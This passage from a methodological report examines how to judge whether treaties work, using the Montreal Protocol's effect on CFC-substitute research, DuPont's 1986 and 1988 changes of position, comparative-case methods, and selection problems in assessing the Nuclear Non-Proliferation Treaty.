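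Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups changed. For example, if patents mentioning a typical substitute rise from 5 a year before the treaty to 30 a year after it, and patents mentioning a typical pollutant rise from 10 to 14, the estimated effect is the substitutes' rise of 25 minus the pollutants' rise of 4, or 21 patents a year. The pollutants' rise stands for whatever affected chemical research in general, such as a growing economy or a busier patent office. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treaty. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. Here they did, but partly because Dugoua had picked the 28 pollutants whose earlier trends were closest to the substitutes'. The parallel trends are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the pollutants had been chosen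 on other grounds.

Dugoua also adjusted for subject matter, so that a boom in polymer research, for example, would not be mistaken for an effect of the treaty. Dugoua used a program to sort the words of the documents into topics, then controlled for how much each molecule's documents dealt with each topic.

For the synthetic control method, Dugoua treated the 14 substitutes as one, counting each document that mentioned any of them, and looked for a weighted mix of pollutants that matched this count and the documents' topics in the years up to 1985. A mix might combine 50% of one pollutant's count, 30% of another's and 20% of a third's. The mix's count after 1987 is the estimate of what the substitutes' count would have been without the treaty. Dugoua also chose weights using data only up to 1980 for patents and 1978 for articles, and the mix still predicted the remaining years before the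 treaty well. This is a stronger test than parallel trends selected in advance, because the later years were not used to choose the weights.

To test whether chance could produce so large a gap, Dugoua repeated the calculation for each pollutant as if the treaty had applied to it. From 1989, the real gap in patents was larger than most of these placebo gaps, and from 1992 the gap in articles was statistically significant. With only 30 pollutants, the test cannot show that the probability of such a gap arising by chance is much lower than one in thirty.

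| Dugoua's estimate of the yearly effect | Patents, 1988–1992 | Articles, 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, for each substitute | 21 more (almost 400%) | 13 more (576%) |
| Synthetic control, for all 14 together | 84 more (135%) | 49 more (177%) |

The manuscript's introduction rounds the figures for articles to 500% and 180%. Both methods show large increases, but the difference-in-differences estimates are about three times those from the synthetic control, and much of the gap probably comes from counting. Difference-in-differences follows each molecule separately, so a patent that names three substitutes is counted three times. If ten patents before the treaty each named one substitute and twenty after it each named three, the number of patents would double, but the number of mentions would rise by 500%, from 10 to 60. About 40% of the patents named more than one substitute.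 Multiplying 21 by 14 gives 294 additional patents a year, but many of those are repeat counts of the same patent, so the synthetic control's figure of 84 is a better estimate of the number of additional patents.

The two comparisons also use different pollutants in different proportions. The adjustment for topics works only in years when at least one document mentioned the molecule, so the larger estimates omit all other years. With those years included and no adjustment, difference-in-differences gives about 17 extra patents and 8 extra articles for each substitute. For these reasons, the smaller percentages are safer to quote, and they still mean that work on substitutes more than doubled.

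### Hidden inventions and worried customers

The timing of patents on CFC substitutes suggests that firms invented more after the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, rather than just patenting what they had already found. Several manufacturers had started research on substitutes in the late 1970s and announced its end around 1981, because they expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. They may have kept successful results secret until there was a market. Dugoua argues that they would then have rushed to file patents as soon as the Protocol was signed, since several firms were working on the same molecules and the first to file would win. Monthly patent counts instead rose gradually over two years, and in much the same way for firms with and without earlier patents on substitutes. Of the 566 firms that patented on substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so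 before.

The lack of a spike in patents makes it unlikely that firms had a large stock of finished inventions, but they could still have had a smaller head start. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied, the two most active firms, filed some patents that later inventors cited heavily, and Dugoua accepts that the two firms were probably ahead on some technologies. Patent counts give these patents the same weight as trivial ones. Firms may also have had know-how that they never patented.

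Firms may also have looked for substitutes because the ozone hole was famous by 1988 and the public no longer wanted to buy CFCs. To test this, Dugoua went through 1,001 requests to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for permission to use particular substitutes in particular products. Six of the 14 molecules had no uses that consumers would see, and were typically used in large industrial chillers and precision cleaning. Patents rose sharply for almost all of these six as well. They rose more for molecules with consumer uses, but this difference disappeared after the adjustment for topics.

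That is good evidence that shoppers were not the main cause. But public alarm can also work through governments. A maker of industrial chillers that doesn't deal with the public may still expect a national ban if voters are frightened, and would then look for a substitute with or without a treaty.

### What the comparison leaves open

Subtracting the pollutants' change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups of chemicals, but not of events that affected only chemicals connected with ozone, and there were several in the late 1980s. Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985 and attributed it to CFCs in March 1988, six months after countries signed the treaty. Research on substitutes was still flat up to 1987, which suggests that the hole alone did not immediately increase it. But Dugoua cites an estimate that energy patents follow changes in energy prices by 3.7 years on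 average. With a similar delay, a surge that becomes clear in 1989 could be a response to the news of 1985. Dugoua also points out that some inventions take only months, so the dates are consistent with the treaty, the hole and the attribution to CFCs all contributing to the surge.

The pollutants also came under new regulation in 1990, when Congress amended the Clean Air Act and told the EPA to set emission standards for them. Dugoua counts patents only up to 1992 because the EPA published its timetable in 1993, but firms could have started responding to the law in 1990. The comparison understates the Protocol's effect on CFC substitutes if the law spurred research on the pollutants, and overstates it if the law led firms to abandon them. Work on substitutes might also have drawn chemists away from the pollutants. Dugoua thinks this unlikely because three-quarters of the organisations with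 patents on substitutes had none on the pollutants used to check this, but the exceptions include large firms such as Dow and BASF.

The same 1990 act wrote the CFC phase-out into American law. Dugoua's estimate therefore covers the combined effect of the signing, the ratifications, the stricter limits of 1990 and 1992, and the national laws that carried them out. Dugoua deliberately defines the effect as the difference from a world in which individual countries took only limited action. The production caps and the trade restrictions applied to the same chemicals at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Dugoua believes that the trade restrictions mattered because they made the treaty credible to firms. This is plausible, but the patent counts would look the same if the caps alone had produced the effect.

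The study also does not measure emissions. Much of the early fall in CFCs did not depend on new molecules, because firms could make large cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs or using them more carefully. Substitutes mattered most for the remaining uses, such as refrigeration and air conditioning, and therefore for getting governments to agree on a complete phase-out.

Dugoua offers an account of how the Protocol led to the fall in CFCs, which also answers Barrett. In Barrett's model, the cost of a cut is fixed. But if making the easy cuts leads firms to invent, later cuts become cheaper. In the example of the ten countries, suppose that a modest first treaty lowers the cost of the $10 million cut to $2.5 million. Each country now gains by making the cut alone, and all ten will sign a second treaty that requires it. An economist who looked only at the second treaty would think it had changed nothing,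 and would miss that the first treaty had made the cut cheap.

This fits the sequence from a 50% cut in 1987 to a full phase-out agreed in 1990, but Dugoua's data do not test it. They do not include costs or connect the patents to the governments' decisions. The rise in patents becomes statistically clear only in 1989, a year before the London meeting, so the governments there must have acted largely on what they expected firms to achieve. Finding out why they expected it would require records of what firms told them.

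## Testing explanations within one case

DuPont's forecasts mattered most to those governments. The company held half of the American market for CFCs in 1985 and 27% of the world market, according to Smith (1998), a study of its ethics. DuPont had fought regulation for more than a decade, but in September 1986 it endorsed an international limit on CFC emissions, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

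Why DuPont did so is disputed. The company credited new science. Jehn states as fact that it was well placed to sell the substitutes. Others point to fear of American regulation or of lawsuits. Dugoua's comparisons between groups of chemicals don't help here, because DuPont is a single case. Process tracing needs no comparison group. It tests rival explanations of one case by looking for the detailed evidence we would expect if each were true.

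### The procedure and its tests

A researcher lists the rival explanations, writes down what each predicts, and then looks for evidence that one predicts and the others do not. Evidence that every rival predicts is worthless for choosing between them, however vivid it is. For DuPont the predictions might look like this:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| New science | A new finding shortly before each change of position, and similar changes at other firms that knew of it |
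| Profit from substitutes | Better prospects for substitutes shortly before each change, and money going into them |
| Fear of US regulation | A growing threat of American rules shortly before each change, and less support for limits among foreign producers |
| Fear of lawsuits | Claims for damages, or legal advice about them, before each change |

Some pieces of evidence matter more than others, and the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted them into four kinds of test. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) presents them in a table that many researchers now use.

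An explanation must pass a hoop test to stay in contention, but passing does not confirm it. One popular explanation for why DuPont stopped resisting CFC regulation in 1986 is that its patent had expired, and this explanation fails a hoop test. Toth, for instance, connects the American restrictions on CFCs with the patent's expiry in 1979, on the theory that DuPont wanted a newly patented product to sell. If expiry explains the change, it should have come shortly before 1986. Smith dates it to the 1940s, and even if Toth's date is right, DuPont kept resisting regulation for seven more years. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, add that DuPont officials denied any influence of patent expiry, but officials would probably have denied it anyway, so the dates are much better evidence.

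Passing a smoking-gun test confirms an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation only somewhat. A 1986 DuPont memo recommending a treaty as a way to push customers onto more expensive chemicals would be a smoking gun for the profit explanation. Maxwell and Briscoe, who spoke to DuPont officials, cite no such memo. Its absence is only weak evidence against the explanation, since few companies would write such a thing down and fewer would release it.

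A straw-in-the-wind test makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* quotes the head of DuPont's Freon division, which made its CFCs, speaking in 1988 of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". A manager who had backed limits for profit might well say that, but so might one who had backed them for some other reason and was now trying to profit from them.

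The remaining kind, the doubly decisive test, confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, but researchers seldom find evidence strong enough for it. Mahoney points out that when the evidence is in doubt, hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests. In *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014), Andrew Bennett, who edited a standard book on the method with Jeffrey Checkel, defines the tests by whether passing is necessary or sufficient for sustaining an explanation. Real evidence rarely fits these definitions exactly, and most of the evidence on DuPont does not.

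### Why DuPont backed limits in 1986

A factor that stayed the same cannot, by itself, explain why conduct changed. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives an example from Chile, where the right-wing opposition agreed in 2005 to end a tax subsidy that benefited the rich, after blocking the same measure several times. The earlier refusals count heavily against the theory that Chile's consensual party institutions produced the agreement, because those institutions had not changed, but hardly count against the theory that the subsidy had become less valuable to the opposition's supporters, since that had changed.

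DuPont had itself refused earlier. In 1980 the National Academy of Sciences predicted ozone depletion of 16%, and the EPA proposed to extend its rules from spray cans to other uses of CFCs. DuPont had identified several substitutes by then, and that year it patented a process for making one of them, HFC-134a. All three ingredients were therefore present to some degree, but DuPont helped found a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and soon afterwards stopped paying for research on substitutes.

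The new evidence by 1986 was mixed. The Academy had cut its estimate to between 2% and 4% in the early 1980s, but the ozone hole had appeared and CFC production was growing again. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, put the growing production into models like those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report. Almost every scenario ended in significant ozone loss. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

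This is good evidence that science played a part, because the review came just before the decision and led to the same conclusion. The public statement that followed fits this explanation less well. In it, DuPont maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, that the uncertainties remained large, and that the models predicted significant depletion if emissions grew to between three and five times their current level. It concluded that limiting emissions would be "prudent". The statement does not mention the ozone hole, but in a newsletter item by Montague from the same period, a DuPont spokesman attributes the decision to the hole and to new findings that CFCs destroy ozone. Perhaps the spokesman gave reporters the reason they would find easiest to understand.

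Clear evidence of a motive supports the profit explanation. CFCs earned DuPont little. Smith puts the after-tax operating income at 3% of sales in the early 1980s. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, with fewer competitors. No customer would pay that while CFCs were on sale, so governments would have to create the market. DuPont came close to saying this in a public statement in 1986. It complained that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives to commercialise substitutes, and estimated that with such incentives it could have them in volume in about five years.

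But the substitutes and their price had been known since the late 1970s. European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough, which would explain the timing. We would then expect DuPont to have spent heavily to exploit its lead, but Smith finds that research on substitutes, as a share of the division's sales, stayed below half of DuPont's average until 1988. The gradual rise in patents that Dugoua found is also hard to reconcile with a secret breakthrough. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives another version of the profit explanation, in which executives realised that limits would raise the price of CFCs themselves. Smith reports instead that DuPont held its prices down after the treaty to keep its customers for the substitutes.

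The biggest change by 1986 was the threat of American rules. The Reagan administration had shown little interest in new rules in the early 1980s, so fighting them had been reasonable. After the ozone hole was discovered, the EPA said publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe report that Steed and the director of the Alliance both believed strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first. DuPont also knew that rules for American firms alone would hurt its business. By Smith's figures, it lost a third of its CFC business after the 1978 spray-can ban, while European firms went on selling CFCs for spray cans. A treaty would bind the Europeans too, and DuPont's support depended on assurances that they would gain no advantage from it.

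The European producers' behaviour helps to distinguish between the explanations. They had access to the same science and, in Maxwell and Briscoe's view, the same long-term interest in substitutes, but their governments had not threatened them in the same way. They accepted a limit only if it left room for growth. This supports fear of regulation as the explanation, but only moderately, because the Europeans also had more spray-can CFC sales to lose.

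Fear of lawsuits remains untested as a motive. Neither Maxwell and Briscoe nor Smith mentions it, but this is weak evidence against it, because a company that feared being sued over CFCs would have had good reason not to tell a researcher.

### Twenty days in March 1988

On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The quotation comes from *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace report hostile to the company, but Smith also records that DuPont took this position early in 1988. Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists reviewing the measurements, announced that ozone had fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

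The profit explanation fits the timing poorly. The market for substitutes is unlikely to have changed that much in twenty days, whereas the science had. Dwight Bedsole of DuPont told Congress that nobody discussed the decision's financial effect during the week it was made. Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, also attributes the company's changes in position to the best available science.

Still, the sequence does not show that DuPont acted on the science for its own sake. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, its officials recognised that the panel's findings would soon bring tighter rules. A company that cared only about ozone would have acted that week, but so would one that cared only about staying ahead of regulators. McFarland's place on the panel might help distinguish these motives. He was its only member from industry, and so may well have known of the findings before Heckert wrote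 to the senators. If DuPont's managers knew too, then they acted because the findings were published, not because of the findings themselves. If the panel's work was confidential and McFarland kept quiet, his membership does not help distinguish the motives. DuPont was also somewhat concerned about credit. Its vice-president for external affairs argued that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont did not do so first.

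The historians disagree about which year was the turning point. Maxwell and Briscoe choose 1986 and think the 1988 announcement only accelerated a transition already under way. Smith's spending figures suggest that DuPont made a serious effort only in 1988, once the treaty had assured it of a market. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, attributes the 1986 change to the growing scientific evidence, and describes the commercial gamble only as something many observers believed in at the time. Falkner also says that DuPont revived its research on substitutes in 1986, before the treaty, and committed over $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. Those figures are compatible with Smith's if the revival started small.

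Other differences are harder to reconcile. Falkner puts DuPont's spending on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s at about $70 million, while Smith gives $3–4 million a year. The larger figure would mean DuPont had a bigger head start and a stronger commercial motive. Smith also says DuPont abandoned its allies in the Alliance, but Maxwell and Briscoe write that the company tried to persuade them and waited for the Alliance's announcement before making its own.

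Smith's overall explanation is that DuPont put shareholders first throughout. That may be true, but it fits DuPont's resistance to regulation in 1980, its support for regulation in 1986 and its continued production of CFCs in the 1990s equally well. Because it fits whatever the company did, a regulator cannot use it to work out what would have made DuPont act differently.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

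Fairfield and Charman think the named tests are unnecessary, because evidence always favours one explanation over another to some degree. Bayes' rule expresses the degree. For two explanations A and B and a piece of evidence E, it can be written in terms of odds:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

Here P(A | E) is the probability of A given the evidence, and P(E | A) is the probability of the evidence if A is true. The odds of A against B after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is.

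Suppose fear of US regulation (A) and new science (B) start out as equally likely explanations. All the numbers here are illustrative. A DuPont manager recalls that the company expected strict American rules, a recollection with a probability of 60% if A is true and 20% if B is true. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 in favor of A. A second manager recalls the same thing, this time with a likelihood ratio of 2, and the odds become 6 to 1. If A and B are the only possibilities, the probability of A is 6/7, or 86%.

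Now suppose the second manager was repeating what the first had said. Given the first recollection, the second is equally probable under A and B, so its ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. This problem comes up constantly in accounts of DuPont's motives, because later writers retell earlier ones. Someone who counted five retellings of a single interview at 3 to 1 each would get odds of 243 to 1.

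The result also depends on the starting odds. A reader who initially thought science four times as likely as fear of regulation would end at 6 to 4 in favour of regulation, or 60%. Fairfield and Charman therefore suggest that researchers try several starting points, or report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds. They also recommend a logarithmic scale borrowed from acoustics, which converts a ratio to decibels by multiplying its base-10 logarithm by ten. Ratios of 3 and 2 become about 5 and 3 decibels, which add up to 8. Nothing in the DuPont case comes near the level that Fairfield and Charman would call decisive, which is around 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1.

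### Weaknesses and replies

One objection is that researchers choose the likelihoods after they know what happened. Someone who has read Heckert's letter and the announcement that followed can easily feel that the science explanation had predicted them. Fairfield and Charman reply that the order in which a researcher learns things makes no difference to the mathematics, so evidence that first suggested an explanation can also support it. In a later article, they used this point to defend the usual practice of moving back and forth between evidence and theory. The logic is right, but a researcher can still overestimate how predictable a known result was. Their practical safeguard is to imagine each rival explanation in turn as true and ask how surprising the evidence would then be, which at least forces the researcher to consider the less favoured explanations.

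They concede that the numbers are partly arbitrary, and that when the evidence conflicts, small changes in them can reverse the conclusion. They see more value in using the numbers to find out where two people disagree. For example, two people can discover that they disagree only about whether to trust Bedsole's testimony. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports a similar defence, that the explicit analysis only makes visible the judgments researchers had to make anyway.

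Leaving out a rival explanation does more damage. Suppose the example has a third explanation, profit from substitutes, that starts out as probable as the other two and fits both recollections as well as fear of regulation does. The final odds for fear of regulation, new science and profit from substitutes are then 6 to 1 to 6. The probability that fear of regulation is the right explanation falls from 86% to 46%, although it is still six times as likely as new science. Fairfield and Charman advise against testing an explanation against the claim that it is false, because it could be false in countless ways. They want researchers to name specific rivals and redo the calculation when they find a new one. This is sensible, but it doesn't help with a rival that nobody has thought of.

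Much of the evidence about DuPont comes from DuPont, which had an interest in looking public-spirited. In later testimony to the House of Representatives, the company listed "responding to the rapid advances in the science" among its contributions and mentioned the National Medal of Technology it had won for CFC policy. Fairfield and Charman treat such evidence as "the company stated this", not as proof that the statement is true. DuPont would probably have praised its own response to science whether or not science had moved it, so the likelihood ratio for this testimony is close to 1. Steed's belief that American rules were coming deserves more weight because it makes the company look less noble, though it too reached historians through people at DuPont.

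The most serious objection in this case is that the causes may have worked only together. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. If they are right, it is a mistake to ask which one was responsible. In a note added in 2019, Collier accepts that rival explanations need not exclude one another. Fairfield and Charman reply that a combination can itself be a hypothesis, for example "both motives, but mostly fear of regulation", as long as the researcher defines the hypotheses so that only one can be true. Three motives already give seven possible combinations, without counting the different ways the motives could have affected one another. Fairfield and Charman admit that explicit calculation becomes unworkable beyond fairly simple causal models. Their own analysis of the Chilean reform used six pieces of evidence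 and ran longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases.

### A different lever for each explanation

If new findings moved DuPont, the policy to copy is public funding for independent measurement, with prompt publication of the results. If profit from substitutes moved it, a regulator should set a schedule that guarantees a market for the safer product and look for the firm that stands to gain from it. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend such alliances between "the green and the greedy". If the company feared American rules, a country with a large market should credibly threaten its own rules while offering a treaty as the alternative. If it feared lawsuits, that would be a reason to make producers liable for the damage their products cause.

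Dialogue Earth draws another lesson, that governments should focus on technology first and let regulation follow. The years before 1986 are evidence against relying on this approach alone. DuPont already had substitutes in 1980 but shelved them because nobody was required to buy them.

A combination of explanations fits the evidence best. The ozone hole made American rules likely, the substitutes made limits bearable and possibly profitable, and a treaty was better for DuPont than domestic rules because it also bound the company's European rivals. If so, a regulator who reproduces only one of these conditions may get the same response DuPont gave in 1980, when it organised a lobby group despite having substitutes and facing the threat of a rule.

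## Comparing a small number of cases

Cases where some of those conditions were missing can help show which ones mattered. The Montreal Protocol includes one such case. According to the *critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, countries gave up almost 95% of their CFC use under the treaty but were slow to give up methyl bromide. The same kinds of expert panel advised on both chemicals, and the parties voted on both under the same rules, so neither feature alone can explain why the CFC phase-out went better.

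But the two chemicals differ in several ways. Producers had more to gain from replacing CFCs, and methyl bromide had more determined defenders and looser exemptions. One pair of cases cannot show which difference mattered. It also cannot show that the shared features were unimportant, since both phase-outs might have failed without them.

### Mill's methods

The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the logic of such comparisons in 1843. In the method of difference, a researcher compares a case where the outcome occurred with one where it did not. If the two cases differ in only one other respect, the researcher concludes that this difference is the cause of the outcome or an indispensable part of the cause. In the method of agreement, the researcher compares several cases where the outcome occurred. If they have only one other circumstance in common, the researcher concludes that it is the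 cause.

Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) illustrate the method of agreement with an example of four students who fall ill after eating different lunches. Coleslaw is the only food that all four ate, so it probably made them ill.

But two of the students also ate pizza, and the other two ate french fries. If the pizza and the fries were both bad, all four students would be ill and the coleslaw could be harmless. The method rules this out only by assuming the illness has a single possible cause.

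Lieberson, in *Small N's and big conclusions* (1991), lists this among four assumptions that researchers need when they use Mill's methods on a few cases. The others are that causes are deterministic (bad coleslaw sickens everyone who eats it), that there are no measurement errors (nobody forgets eating a mouthful of something), and that causes don't interact (the coleslaw isn't harmful only with iced tea). Lieberson considers these assumptions usually inappropriate for social processes, and the ozone case supports his view. Historians disagree about basic facts such as how much DuPont spent on substitutes, and its change of position probably needed several causes at once.

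*Quality Meets Quantity* (Sekhon, 2004) opens with a passage in which Mill ridicules people who reasoned this way about "the affairs of nations". They argued that something cannot have contributed to one country's prosperity if another country prospered without it. It would be the same mistake to argue that trade sanctions cannot have mattered for the ozone treaty because another treaty succeeded without them. The other treaty may have succeeded for a different reason.

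Sekhon adds that researchers who say they are using the method of difference are often using the method of agreement twice, once on the successes and once on the failures. That approach is much weaker. Laboratory researchers can remove a suspected cause and put it back while everything else stays the same, but researchers studying treaties cannot.

### Sixty-four kinds of case

Suppose six conditions might decide whether a limit on a technology works: a substitute exists, the harm is visible, few firms make the product, outsiders can measure compliance, countries that stay out lose trade, and a powerful country wants the limit. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. The ozone, nuclear and encryption cases cover at most three of them.

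To isolate the effect of having a substitute, a researcher needs two cases that differ in that condition and match on the other five. Ten cases with ten different combinations of conditions make 45 pairs. If the combinations were random, each pair would have a 1 in 63 chance of differing only in the substitute, so the expected number of useful pairs would be only 45/63, or about 0.7. Even a useful pair would test the substitute in just one of the 32 settings that the other five conditions can form. Adding a seventh condition doubles the number of possible combinations from 64 to 128.

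Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) is a more systematic way to handle such cases. The sociologist Charles Ragin developed it for comparing large social units such as countries, the usual meaning of "the comparative method" (Ragin, *The Comparative Method*). The researcher makes a table with a row for each combination of conditions, records which cases fall in each row and whether they succeeded, and then simplifies the successful combinations. Suppose one limit succeeded where few firms made the product, outsiders lost trade and a substitute existed, and another succeeded under the same conditions but without a substitute. The substitute seems to have made no difference, so the researcher drops it from the conditions for success.

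QCA can produce several recipes for the same outcome, and each recipe can combine several conditions, so it does not need Lieberson's assumptions that an outcome has a single cause and that causes do not interact. Later versions also allow some exceptions. But ten cases leave at least 54 of the 64 rows empty, and the researcher must either accept long, narrow recipes or guess what would have happened in the missing rows. In the example, the decision to drop the substitute depends on a single case, and it would have no support if a historian found that this case had a substitute after all.

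The method also cannot identify a condition that researchers did not list. It cannot show whether a policy measure caused success or whether governments adopted it because they already expected to succeed.

### Successes without failures

Many arguments from history use only cases that ended the same way. This is called selection on the outcome, and Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example of how it can mislead. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid growth in developing countries most often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, governments kept tight control over workers during the years of fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

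Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they suppressed unions and strikes, using human rights reports prepared for the US Congress, and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth within East Asia but 7% across the developing world, where the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Scholars of East Asia had unintentionally selected on the outcome, because economies there grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America. The pattern that had persuaded people that repression promotes growth disappears once slow-growing countries are in the sample. Geddes does not claim to have disproved the theory, since the test does not control for other factors.

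The same thing can happen with policy levers. Suppose a researcher finds ten successful technology agreements and discovers that nine of them used a particular lever, such as inspections. That looks decisive until someone also looks up the thirty agreements that failed:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lever | 9 | 27 | 9 of 36, or 25% |
| Without the lever | 1 | 3 | 1 of 4, or 25% |

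The lever made no difference to the success rate. It was common among the successes because it was common in all the cases. If only 9 of the 30 failures had used it, the success rate would have been 50% with the lever (9 of 18) and about 5% without it (1 of 22). The ten successes are identical in both versions, so studying them alone cannot show which version is true. Studying only the failures would be equally misleading, because 27 of the 30 used the lever, which makes it look ineffective.

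Even with the failures included, there are too few cases. Only four agreements in the table lacked the lever, and three of them failed. If a historian reclassified one of those failures as a success, the success rate without the lever would double from 25% to 50%, and the lever would look harmful.

Comparing rates does at least prevent a different error, which Sekhon finds in Geddes's own paper. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued that foreign threats helped cause the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, and Geddes tested this on other countries. Sekhon accepts that Geddes's cases count against foreign threat as a necessary or sufficient cause of revolution, but the same cases support the weaker claim that a threat makes revolution more likely. Similarly, a few treaties that failed despite trade sanctions would not refute the claim that sanctions make a treaty more likely to succeed.

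A success can still be worth studying by itself, since a historian can trace DuPont's decisions without also studying failed treaties. But David Collier and James Mahoney argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996) that even researchers who do not want to generalise should worry about selection. They add that disputes about selection are often about which cases are the right comparison. The Montreal Protocol might be unusual among all treaties but fairly typical of treaties that restrict a product made by a few large firms.

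### Countries that choose to join

Even a complete count of successes and failures can mislead, because governments choose which treaties to join. The longest dispute about this problem concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the treaty promise not to acquire them and to open their nuclear facilities to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

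In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. No country has built one while under the inspections required by the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and three of the nine, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the treaty. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (2021) gives two explanations for this record. Optimists argue that the treaty restrains its members, because inspections make cheating more likely to be discovered and civilian nuclear plant operators have an interest in compliance. Pessimists such as Richard Betts argue that the treaty results from restraint rather than causing it, since most countries that join did not want the bomb anyway.

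If the pessimists are right, a useless treaty can still have an impressive record. Suppose 80 of 100 countries have no interest in the bomb and 20 want one. All 80 join the treaty, along with 4 of the 20. Half of the interested countries in each group, members and non-members, try to build a bomb. Then 2 of the 84 members try, or about 2%, compared with 8 of the 16 non-members, or 50%. The treaty has stopped nobody, and the whole difference comes from a confounder, interest in the bomb.

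In the example, comparing only the interested countries removes the confounder. Half of those inside the treaty try to build a bomb (2 of 4), as do half of those outside (8 of 16), so the difference disappears. Real governments don't reveal their interest this clearly, so in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used other information to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, and matched members with non-members that looked similar in a given year. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* gives their estimates of the probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year as 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Fuhrmann and Lupu also counted 13 quantitative studies of the question. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

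CSIS considers the matched comparison the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the matter. Governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide it, so two countries that look alike to a researcher may differ in how much they want them. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. A difference in how much leaders want the bomb might be large enough, because few things could have more influence on whether a country pursues it.

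Superpower pressure is another possible confounder. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and restrained their own allies. Such pressure might lead an ally both to sign the treaty and to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. The treaty's own effect depends on whether the superpowers could have applied the pressure as effectively without it.

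The treaty may also attract governments that don't want nuclear weapons and restrain those that do. A government might join sincerely and then lose power to one that wants nuclear weapons. The new leaders would find it hard to leave, because expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. In a similar dispute in 2005, Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered Jana von Stein's work on selection into treaties. They found both effects at once, according to Poliscidata's *New View on Treaty Effects*.

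Evidence from individual cases leans towards the view that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained its members to some degree. From 2003, IAEA reports exposed much of Iran's secret nuclear programme, and sanctions followed. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first nuclear test, which suggests that its leaders found membership an obstacle. Neither case shows how large the treaty's effect was, but both are hard to explain if the treaty had no effect and its members simply never wanted the bomb.

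### A base rate for treaties

The NPT and the Montreal Protocol are two of more than 250,000 international treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked for every quantitative study of a treaty's effects. They found 224 and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their authors intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Asked whether treaties work, Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, answered "Not really" in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

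For the five weaker fields, Hoffman and colleagues also compared four design features of treaties. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. In a commentary in *Nature*, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater are similarly pessimistic about environmental treaties. According to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*, they think most have been ineffective and many were designed for more manageable problems than today's.

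This evidence is much broader than a handful of favourite cases, and it is directly relevant to proposals for AI treaties. But pooling the results can obscure how large the effects were. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade, Hoffman and colleagues converted every result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). Suppose one treaty cut child labour by 1%, with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, and another cut pollution by 40%, with a standard error of 25 points. Their Z-statistics are 4 and 1.6. The much smaller effect scores higher because researchers measured it more precisely.

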